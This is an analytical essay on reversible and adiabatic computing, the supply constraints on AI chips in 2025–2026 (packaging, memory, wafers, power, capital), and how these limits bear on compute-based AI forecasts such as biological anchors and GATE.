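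Vaire's best-known figure, a 4,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency, is a goal. Boing Boing (2025), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that Earley expects to reach it over 10 to 15 years by recovering 99.97% of the energy. The chip would then waste about 0.03%, whereas Ice River's adder wastes 71%. Peddie still described the company's chips as proofs of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* (April 2026). Vaire hopes to sell its first product in 2027 or 2028.

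A superconducting memory bit has come much closer to the physical minimum, although it isn't reversible logic. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports that researchers estimate the bit can switch with about five times the minimum energy, a million times less than today's chips use. But it works at −269 °C, and even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules to remove one joule of heat from something that cold. That cuts the advantage to about 14,000-fold, and real refrigerators, which need several times as much energy, reduce it further.

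Nobody seems to have made the demonstration that DeBenedictis expected in 2014. He pointed to a researcher in New York, probably Vasili Semenov of Stony Brook University, whose superconducting circuit already ran below 1 kT and might become a logic circuit after a couple more versions. Frank's 2019 survey lists Semenov's results as near kT and the work as no longer active. A group at Yokohama National University had a working superconducting test chip by 2019, but the group's figures below the Landauer limit came from simulations.

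### Why the power supply is the hardest part

The power supply of an adiabatic chip has to raise and lower its voltage millions or billions of times a second and recover the energy each time. Engineers do this with a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth between a coil and the chip's capacitance. The coil's wire has resistance, so each cycle loses some energy. Frank calls designing an efficient supply "almost the entire problem" and thinks most researchers in the field have ignored it.

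Results look much better when they leave out losses in the power supply. In Frank's own simulations, which left out these losses, an adiabatic circuit running at 1 megahertz used less than a hundredth of the power of an ordinary one. At a lower speed, where it was most efficient, it recovered at least 99.99% of its energy. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, calculated that adiabatic circuits could be about 400 times as efficient as ordinary ones at the same voltage. This figure is for chips that run slowly enough to use about a hundredth of a watt, and it doesn't count the extra circuitry that a reversible design needs.

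Researchers have known since 1993 that coils were a problem. DeBenedictis calculated that a 100-watt, one-square-centimetre chip covered with copper coils could be at most 6 or 13 times as efficient at 1 gigahertz, depending on the coils' shape, even if nothing but the coils wasted energy. A common rule of thumb is that a newcomer must be ten times better before customers will switch, so even the higher limit leaves almost no room for other losses. Vaire's chip also uses custom coils, according to Cadence, whose software Vaire used to design them. Vaire would need a much better kind of resonator to reach a 4,000-fold gain, which is far above DeBenedictis's limits.

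DeBenedictis proposes superconducting coils that store energy in the motion of electrons instead of a magnetic field, so they can be small and close together. In one simulation, a circuit with these coils returned 29/30 of its energy. The coils have to be very cold, so they might first be used in chips that control quantum computers, which are already refrigerated. Such a chip would need only one or two layers of coils, while an AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds, which nobody can manufacture yet.

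Reversible chips also need design software that hardly exists. Engineers designed Ice River partly by hand, and chip factories don't offer ready-made reversible components. The circuits need extra timing signals as well, 24 or more in one early design. These problems look easier to solve with money than the resistance of copper does.

Frank told Muehlhauser that nobody had a complete and realistic model of a machine with many interacting parts that could coast through a long computation while losing almost no energy. He said the field had "yet to answer definitively, one way or the other" whether anyone could build one. In 2019 he still listed such a model as missing. The lack of a model matters most for computers that would run far below 1 kT per operation. Recovering most of the energy in today's much stronger signals needs no new theory, as Ice River has shown on a small scale.

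### How much of the delay money explains

A lack of money probably explains much of why the first complete chip came so late. Vaire built Ice River with about $5 million in funding and a 22-nanometre process that was more than ten years old. The chip's power supply grew out of work at Sandia that started with $250,000 a year. Physicists had proposed in 1978 that coils and capacitors could recycle a chip's energy, so a well-funded team could plausibly have built something similar in the 2000s.

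But it would have been hard to sell. Before 2000, the efficiency of ordinary chips doubled every 1.6 years, so they would have matched a 30% saving in about ten months, and a company lost very little by ignoring reversible computing.

Lack of funding explains less of why nobody sells a reversible processor today. A better-funded programme could have paid for better design software and tested more resonators, but copper coils would still have wasted energy. More funding might also have led researchers to try superconducting coils sooner. However, DeBenedictis says suitable materials became available only recently, and they came out of separately funded work on superconducting electronics. Even with superconducting coils, a reversible AI chip cannot be built until someone learns to stack hundreds of layers of coils or finds a material that stores far more energy.

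## What limits the growth of AI computing power in 2025 and 2026

Researchers in reversible computing have worked with a few million dollars at a time, while companies that buy ordinary AI chips are spending hundreds of billions and still can't get as many as they want. Their shortage shows how much extra spending can increase computing power within a year or two.

### How much of the growth comes from spending

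The computing power purchased equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Together these rates imply that spending grows by about 68% a year. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year.

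The yearly figures in the table come from Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly chip sales, which add up to $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. The last column gives spending's share of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| | Compute | Spending | Price-performance | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold, 2023 to 2024 | × 3.8 | × 3.1 | × 1.2 | 85% |
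| AI chips sold, 2024 to 2025 | × 3.1 | × 1.6 | × 1.9 | 43% |
| AI chips sold, yearly trend | × 2.5 | × 1.7 | × 1.5 | 56% |
| Training a leading model, yearly trend | × 5 | × 3.5 | × 1.4 | 78% |

Spending's share of the growth in computing power halved between 2024 and 2025, mainly because Nvidia changed products. In 2024 buyers mostly bought more H100s and closely related chips. In 2025 they switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which provides about twice as much computing power per dollar. Over the two years, spending accounts for about two thirds of the growth.

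Peak performance doesn't capture all the improvements in newer chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year when its computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, technology accounts for a larger share of the growth.

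However, AI developers have nearly exhausted the gains from using shorter numbers. They have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and each halving roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds little or no room for further reductions. The price-performance figures above multiply operations by their number of bits, so they mostly exclude this gain and won't show when it ends.

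### The money going in

Five companies plan to spend up to $828 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, which is not far below the US defence budget (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion.

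By August the largest cloud companies also had $3 trillion in AI commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, according to the industry newsletter *Digital Power Digest* (Ruppel, 2026). They rely on debt, leases and guarantees to secure supplies years ahead.

Most spending on AI chips goes to Nvidia, whose profit margins are relatively high, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia cut its prices, performance per dollar would jump, but factories wouldn't produce any more chips that year.

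Spending can also grow faster than computing power when chips are scarce and buyers with more money bid up their price. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, renting an H100 chip cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although older chips normally get cheaper every year.

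### Six candidate limits

More AI computing power requires chips, buildings, electricity and money. The chips need logic (the part that calculates), memory, and the packaging that joins them, each from a different production line.

| | Time needed to add capacity | How tight it has been | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | capacity grew almost fivefold in two years | tightest in late 2024 and early 2025 | engineering delay |
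| High-bandwidth memory | several years for a new fab | tight since 2025, probably through 2027 | low investment in 2023 and 2024, stalled density |
| Leading-edge wafers | two to four years for a new fab | tight since late 2025 | low investment in 2023 and 2024 |
| Data centre buildings | about two years for a gigawatt | seldom the tightest | construction time |
| Electricity and grid connections | often longer than the building | the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 | permits, equipment, local opposition |
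| Capital | months | available to the leading labs, harder for others | lenders' doubts about repayment |

Physical law does not set any of the six limits. The physics of leakage and wiring helps determine how much computing each chip can do, but it does not limit how many fabs TSMC can build.

### Packaging and memory

In the leading AI chips, TSMC mounts logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, a step called packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC responded by expanding its capacity, which Epoch AI estimates rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The shortage eased but didn't disappear. CNAS reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million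 to three million because of packaging constraints.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the next bottleneck. It stacks ordinary memory dies so that a chip can read from all of them at once. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the previous generation's H200. Epoch AI calculates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. By then, all three manufacturers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) had effectively sold out.

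This shortage is partly an engineering problem. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard memory. Memory chip density has also hardly improved in a decade, so manufacturers can't raise output much without building fabs. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* adds that taller stacks need thinner dies and finer connections, so packaging also limits memory supply.

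Manufacturers can convert standard memory lines to HBM, but this leaves less memory for other customers. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and CNAS cites forecasts that shortages and higher prices would shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

### Wafers

For a while, leading-edge logic was easier for AI companies to get than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because they could outbid phone and PC makers for it. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones and PCs used most of the remaining logic, while almost no other buyers of HBM were left to outbid.

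That advantage doesn't last long at these growth rates. If AI's use of wafers doubled every year and total output stayed the same, AI would need all of it in about three years. Capacity runs short sooner on the processes that AI chips use. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. By the end of the year they were at or above 100%, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance.

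In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand for the company's advanced processes was about three times its capacity. In April 2026, he didn't expect supply to catch up until 2027. A fab takes two to four years to build, so a customer who offers TSMC more money today can get ahead of other customers but can't get an additional fab before about 2028.

### Electricity and buildings

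AI's electricity use keeps rising in step with spending, even though chips are getting more efficient. Computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on AI chips still adds roughly as many watts of demand as before. When spending grows by 70% a year, the power demand it adds grows at a similar rate. By late 2025 AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

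Companies can easily afford the electricity for their data centres, but they struggle to get connected on time. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. If everything in it wore out after five years, leaving it idle for one year would waste $7.6 billion, more than eight times its annual running costs. Companies will therefore pay very high prices for power that arrives on time.

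A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. New power plants usually take longer, and in the US they have often waited several years for permission to connect to the grid. Ruppel counts strain on the grid and local opposition among the binding constraints. Developers therefore value sites that already have a large grid connection. Several of the companies building data centres for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are bitcoin miners that had secured power for their own machines.

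So far, construction has kept up. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis holds the record, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that pace of doubling, the record would be about 6 million by then, so growth is likely to slow unless someone builds a larger site.

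Shortages of power and chips can also worsen each other. CNAS points out that a company that expects to run short of electricity orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. There are then too few chips when the power becomes available. The old technology roadmaps were meant to solve this coordination problem, but AI companies and their suppliers have no shared roadmap.

### Whether money is the limit

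Some people in the business think capital is scarcer than any of these. The Information calls it the main bottleneck in a report on a panel with executives of three companies that rent out AI chips. The report cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Meeting that demand could cost nearly $7 trillion.

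Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the leading labs, using Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Within months, lenders had provided or promised nearly $50 billion.

Most of it, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on the part without a guarantee, which is also repaid last. On $24 billion, the lower rate saves up to $660 million a year in interest.

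The two accounts are compatible, because a lab whose suppliers will guarantee its debts can borrow more than its sales would justify, while a smaller company without a guarantor can't. But guarantees concentrate the risk. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom would owe up to $29 billion just as demand for its chips was falling.

Over a longer period, capital could also limit the leading labs' growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total has grown about threefold. OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the industry because they started with a small share, together perhaps 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. At those rates, a 20% share would become about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would depend on the industry's. With price-performance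 improving by 49% a year, fourfold annual growth in computing power would require spending to rise 2.7-fold a year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $7 trillion in 2029.

### Why chipmakers built so little in 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and spending on AI chips tripled between 2023 and 2024. Yet TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in both 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. Most fabs that could have relieved the 2026 shortage had to be started in those two years, so the shortage resulted largely from these companies' decision not to build them.

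The suppliers had recently built too much capacity. Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled chip orders, then couldn't get chips when sales recovered. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cost carmakers $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Customers began ordering more chips than they needed, to make sure they got enough. Chipmakers expanded to meet those orders, but many of the orders didn't reflect real demand, and the chipmakers were left with idle factories.

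Repeated gluts have reduced the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main ones. Those three were losing money on memory in 2023 when they cut their investment. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has told investors that it would be "a big disaster" if the company weren't careful in responding to AI demand.

The earlier example of a $29 billion fab shows the risk a foundry takes. If the fab uses an existing process, the foundry has no new development cost to recover and can earn $15,000 above running costs on each of the 3 million wafers it makes in five years.

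| Share of capacity sold | Income after running costs | Profit over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $45 billion | $16 billion |
| 64% | $29 billion | none |
| 30% | $13.5 billion | −$15.5 billion |

If a new fab will be either full or 30% full, the foundry should build it only if it thinks there is at least a 49% chance of filling it. In 2023 a cautious manager could reasonably have put that chance lower. In early 2025 almost a third of the capacity of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines was still unused.

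The buyers reply that this calculation leaves out what a shortage costs everyone else. Elon Musk says he has asked TSMC, Samsung and Micron to "please build more fabs faster". Huang has claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn four times as much with twice the computing power, though his company is their main chip supplier and would gain from selling them more.

The buyers are right that TSMC has less to gain from new fabs than they do. Components for the four largest American designers' chips cost $52 billion in 2025, and logic made up about 13 to 14% of that, or $7 billion. Buyers worldwide paid $196 billion for AI chips that year. TSMC also earns money from packaging, but it still receives a small part of what its wafers are worth to the final buyers, and it alone bears the risk of an empty fab. A company in that position will build less capacity than its customers want, even if its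 forecasts are perfect.

Fear of another glut may not fully explain the low investment in 2023 and 2024. With three memory makers and one dominant foundry, a supplier that holds back investment gets higher prices and loses few customers, so market power would have had the same effect. Suppliers' responses when customers offer to take on the risk can help distinguish the two explanations. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the lithography machines. A supplier that only feared a glut should accept such offers, while one that was profiting from the shortage might not.

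Prepayment doesn't remove all the danger, since a customer can still go bankrupt. Chipmakers also have to judge how far the orders are independent evidence of demand, because suppliers now guarantee some of the debt that finances them. Nvidia is helping to arrange guarantees for as much as $500 billion of computing investment, according to Ruppel.

The suppliers are now expanding, though more slowly than their customers. Asian chipmakers were expected to invest $136 billion in 2026, 25% more than the year before, according to a report cited by CNAS. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. TSMC is keeping some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand disappears.

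### Whether scaling laws have taken over from Moore's law

AI companies have their own trend to plan by. A scaling law relates the compute used to train a model to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In a simple form,

loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is the training compute and a and b are constants. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI fitted a b of about 0.05 for language models. With that value, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, and a fivefold increase every year lowers it by about 8% a year. A steady percentage improvement therefore needs exponential growth in compute, much as Moore's law needed exponential growth in research effort.

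Investors such as Activant Capital, in *Sizing the market for AI compute* (2026), reason from the observation that models perform better with more computing power, in training or in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI developers as betting that computing power will remain important.

Unlike Moore's law, a scaling law has no dates in it. It predicts a model's loss from the amount of compute used to train it, and believing in that relation doesn't make it more accurate. But belief can affect how much compute people buy. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because labs that expect their rivals to maintain that pace have reason to raise the money to match them. Investors still have to guess what customers will pay for a better model, since a scaling law doesn't predict revenue.

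The larger difference is that toolmakers and chipmakers both worked to the old roadmaps, while AI companies and their suppliers had different expectations. AI companies planned on exponential growth, and their suppliers planned on another cycle of boom and bust. Chipmakers cut their investment in 2023 even though OpenAI's scaling law had been public since 2020. If shared expectations had set the pace of AI computing, this shortage should have been much milder.

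Revenue seems to have done more than any trend line to sustain investment. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its annualised revenue reportedly passed $65 billion in August 2026, so customers were by then paying more than the computing cost. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta kept building to what it thought was an aggressive assumption and then finding that it wanted more. This seems similar to the way chipmakers once used revenue to fund further advances, except that the companies building computing capacity now also borrow heavily.

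### Larger versions of existing designs

If people are confident that more of the same will work, they may neglect designs that would work better. Five companies plan to spend $828 billion in 2026, almost 700 times what the six start-ups with unusual chip technology raised. That gap is not good evidence of neglect, because the $828 billion is for machines that work today and the start-ups' money is for research.

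Lenders to Anthropic's project can seize the TPU racks if payments stop, but this protects them only if somebody else would want the racks, so an untried chip would make poor collateral. A start-up may also struggle to get wafers even if it has money, because TSMC and the memory makers favour customers with a long record when they have more orders than they can fill.

However, buyers also use chips that Nvidia didn't design. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100, partly because Google pays roughly what the chip costs to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. Investors are also considering putting large sums into newcomers. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* mentions a joint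 venture that the investment firm Coatue has proposed with the chip start-up MatX.

Google's and Amazon's chips, like Nvidia's, are still silicon chips made in ordinary foundries. The boom has funded new designs of this kind, but comparatively little money has gone to technologies that need a new kind of switch or factory. This is largely because those technologies take a long time to develop, and a company short of computing power in 2026 can't use a device that arrives in 2032.

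### What happens if revenue disappoints

Investors had started to worry by autumn 2026. In the third quarter, four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, all except Microsoft, spent more on investment than their operations brought in. On 30 October, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in share value, partly because of this spending and partly because Intel issued a weak forecast.

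CFi.CN's *AI烧钱难刹车 科技巨头2026资本支出或飙至8600亿美元* (2026) reports an August survey by Bank of America in which 71% of fund managers thought no AI giant would announce a spending cut that year. For the second month running, respondents also named AI investment as the most likely trigger of a systemic credit crisis. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses, and that a downturn among technology companies could spread through the whole economy.

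A fall in spending wouldn't stop AI computing power from growing. Suppose the world's stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, no chips are retired, and performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year.

| Yearly spending on chips | Growth of the stock in the first year | In the second year |
|---|---|---|
| keeps growing by 68% | × 2.5 | × 2.5 |
| stays flat | × 1.9 | × 1.7 |
| falls by half and stays there | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |

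Price-performance might not keep improving for long in a slump, because chip sales fund chip research. In the short run it could improve even faster, as sellers cut prices to keep their factories busy. Most of the fabs that chipmakers started building in 2026 will open in 2028 or later. If demand has fallen by then, memory makers and TSMC will have the glut they feared, and anyone who still wants AI chips will be able to buy them cheaply.

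## What each view implies for AI forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress start with computing power. The forecaster estimates how many operations it would take to train an AI system with some ability, then works out when a developer could afford them. In a model of this kind that Epoch AI describes, spending and price-performance together give the number of operations, which the model then adjusts for better algorithms:

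effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

A limit on any of the three factors moves the forecast date, but only if progress reaches the limit before that date.

### Biological anchors

The best-known early forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing it would take to train, so Cotra based estimates on quantities from biology. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the lowest estimate was about 10²⁸ operations, based on what a human brain computes between birth and age 32. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was based on the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

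Cotra's forecast limited both hardware progress and spending. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, then level off after a millionfold improvement. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

A millionfold improvement takes 20 halvings, or 50 years, so the hardware limit wouldn't be reached until the 2070s. If the US economy grows by 3% a year, spending reaches its limit in about 2042, three decades before hardware does. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050 until she moved it to 2040 in 2022.

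In a 2022 forecasting tournament, about 30 superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, answered questions close to Cotra's. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their answers implied a halving of computing prices every 4.1 years and a doubling of spending on the largest training run every 8.4 years. With those rates, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090. Some of the forecasters cited physical limits and the slower fall in prices since 2010. Others thought companies were cutting costs and couldn't keep raising their spending.

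The tournament's forecasters greatly underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and by one estimate, actual costs had passed that by 2023. The cost of training leading models has doubled about every seven months. AI chips have also improved faster than either forecast, with performance per dollar doubling every 1.7 years since 2023, although the tournament's question was about widely used processors in general.

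Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Computing power grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms contributed a further factor of 3.0, where Cotra had expected 1.3. That underestimate accounts for about three quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had based the algorithm forecast mainly on one study of image recognition, and had written that it was the part she had researched least.

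In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, in which AI also speeds up its own development. The newer figures moved Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Which limits matter depends on the forecast date. A memory shortage or a loss of confidence among lenders can delay an AI advance expected in 2030, while a hardware ceiling in the 2070s would come too late to affect it. Forecasts for later dates depend more on research budgets and eventually on physics.

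### Where GATE puts its limits

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, treats computing power as part of the world economy. In the model, AI automates some tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output buys more chips and research. Its equations include several of the limits people argue about.

The first equation makes computing power more expensive when people try to add it quickly. Let x be the rate at which they add it, as a share of the existing stock per year. The average cost, relative to the normal price, is

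cost = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

Here a is a delay, set at two years because fabs have typically taken 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. The exponent χ, which is 4 by default, sets how steeply costs rise.

| Computing power added, as a yearly rate | Growth of the stock in a year, if no chips retire | Average cost | Cost of the last unit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.1 | 1.3 times normal | 1.7 times normal |
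| 50% | × 1.6 | 3.8 times normal | 8 times normal |
| 110% | × 3.0 | 12 times normal | 33 times normal |

The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, but buyers paid nowhere near 12 times the normal price, and performance per dollar improved. Suppliers mostly made customers wait instead of charging as much as buyers would pay, and AI companies took over memory and wafers that would have gone into phones and PCs. The equation may fit better once that capacity runs out and all further growth needs new fabs. But *GATE* supports an exponent of 4 only with the general argument that the supply chain is hard to expand, and prices in 2025 suggest that 4 is too high.

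A second equation governs price-performance, H. With R for yearly spending on hardware research,

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × Λ(H)

This resembles the model that Bloom and colleagues used for chips, with two changes. The exponent λ is only 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by just 10%. The factor Λ is a ceiling. It starts at 1 and falls to 0 as H approaches a maximum, by default 100,000 times its starting level:

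Λ(H) = (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H₀)

In this model, physical limits slow progress long before hardware reaches the ceiling. When hardware has improved about 300-fold, it is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, and Λ has halved the growth rate.

The last limit is heat. If Q is the number of operations that all the world's AI chips could perform in a year, the usable number is

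g(Q) = Q / (1 + Q/C_L)

where C_L is 2 × 10³⁸. When Q is a tenth of C_L, 91% of it is usable, and when the two are equal, half is. Epoch AI calculated C_L from the estimate by Ho and colleagues of the best efficiency that ordinary chips could reach. It multiplied this by 1% of the energy the Earth gives off each year, which is about 100 times what people now use.

However, the efficiency estimate is for 4-bit operations, while the model measures its stock of chips by the H100's 16-bit speed. A 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy according to the conversion in *GATE*'s appendix, so the cap should be about 10³⁷.

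*GATE* cites an estimate that the world's AI chips had a capacity of 3 × 10²⁹ operations a year in 2023. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, reaching even the lower cap would take about 19 years. If spending on chips kept growing at its recent 68% a year, it would by then exceed $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. Heat could therefore become the binding constraint only if AI had already made the economy many times larger.

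Expectations play a smaller role in the model. In its basic version, an ideal planner foresees everything and chooses the best investment for society, so no memory maker holds back on spending because of the last glut. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how much computing power automation will require, which can lower investment. Neither version includes separate companies that guess at each other's plans.

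### Ten years of growth with one factor stopped

How much a limit slows the growth of AI computing depends on whether it stops growth in spending or in price-performance. Suppose spending on AI chips grows 1.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, both somewhat slower than in recent years.

| After five years | Spending in year ten | Price-performance in year ten | Computing power bought |
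|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep growing | × 57.7 | × 20.1 | × 1,160 |
| Spending stops growing | × 7.6 | × 20.1 | × 153 |
| Price-performance stops improving | × 57.7 | × 4.5 | × 259 |
| Both stop | × 7.6 | × 4.5 | × 34 |

Someone who thinks physics sets the pace would worry most that price-performance will stop improving, while someone who thinks markets do would worry that spending will stop growing. On these numbers, an end to hardware progress would slow the growth of computing power less than a halt in spending growth would, because spending was growing faster than price-performance.

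But the table treats the two factors as independent. Chip sales pay for the research that improves chips, so if sales stop growing, research budgets probably will too. In the model of diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues used, a constant research budget improves price-performance over t years by a factor of

(1 + βrt)^(1/β)

where r is the growth rate at the start, here ln 1.35 or 0.30, and β sets how quickly progress gets harder. The result for year ten depends on β.

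| If research spending also stops growing after five years | Computing power bought in year ten |
|---|---|
| Progress doesn't get harder (β = 0) | × 153 |
| *GATE*'s default (β = 0.077) | × 141 |
| The estimate for transistor counts by Bloom and colleagues (β = 0.2) | × 126 |
| Steady progress needs research to grow as fast as chip sales (β = 1.35) | × 77 |

In the last row, price-performance improves by only 10% a year by the end of the decade. The truth is probably between the extremes, since the two estimates based on data are both well below 1.35. Most of the research for chips that go on sale two or three years after a halt would also have been paid for already, so the damage would be delayed.

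Spending on AI chips also depends on the chips improving. If spending grows 1.5-fold a year, the $196 billion that buyers spent in 2025 becomes $11 trillion in ten years, about a tenth of today's world output. Buyers are unlikely to pay that if chips have stopped improving, because they would have little reason to replace working machines and a dollar would buy no more computing than it did the year before. The 259-fold figure is therefore too high.

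If expectations set the pace, both factors could also change suddenly. Companies invest partly because they believe forecasts of powerful AI, so a widely believed forecast of a slowdown could lead them to cut spending before any physical or financial limit forced them to.

### How a forecast from 2014 has done

In 2014 Muehlhauser asked DeBenedictis, the Sandia engineer, to predict computing in 2030. DeBenedictis based his answers on the energy of logic gates. He thought a typical logic operation, including its wiring, used about 50,000 kT at the time, and he expected this to fall to 2,000 kT by 2030. That would be a 25-fold improvement, whereas Moore's law had led people to expect about 1,000-fold.

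He used Titan as his baseline for price, a supercomputer that cost $97 million and ran a standard test at 17.5 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second. He forecast a 25-fold improvement in performance per dollar for conventional supercomputers, or 100-fold with better designs. Specialised AI machines might improve 1,000-fold, to 181 billion operations a second per dollar.

The table compares these forecasts with recent machines. El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, cost about $600 million and came into service in 2024.

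| | Start | Forecast for 2030 | Recent hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per logic operation | 50,000 kT | 2,000 kT | roughly 12,000 kT (H100) |
| 64-bit operations per joule | 2.1 billion (Titan) | 25 times as many, if they follow the gates | 59 billion, or 28 times as many (El Capitan) |
| 64-bit operations a second per dollar | 0.18 billion (Titan) | 4.5 billion, or 18 billion with better designs | 2.9 billion (El Capitan) |
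| Operations a second per dollar, AI machines | none given | 181 billion | about 66 billion at 16 bits, 130 billion at 8 and 260 billion at 4 (Blackwell, peak) |

Whole machines have already passed the 25-fold improvement in energy efficiency, but individual gates probably haven't. Gates have improved about fourfold if the earlier estimate of 48 attojoules per switch for the H100 is roughly right, but that estimate depends on a guess about how many transistors switch at once. DeBenedictis expected a large gain from lowering the supply voltage to 0.3 volts, but chips still need about 0.7. Designers made up the difference by getting more arithmetic out of each switch.

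Energy efficiency would seem to have improved far more if we compared operations on numbers of different lengths. The H100 performs about 660 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as Titan did 64-bit operations. Shorter numbers need much smaller multipliers, which accounts for a factor of about 16 and leaves a 41-fold improvement.

For AI machines, the comparison can fairly include shorter numbers, because DeBenedictis expected such machines to use special data types and thought the 64-bit arithmetic of supercomputers suited them poorly. But the Blackwell figures are peak speeds for chips alone, whereas Titan's price covered the whole machine and its speed was measured in a test. If the rest of an AI machine costs as much as its chips, and programs reach half the peak speed, the Blackwell figures fall to about 16, 33 and 66 billion.

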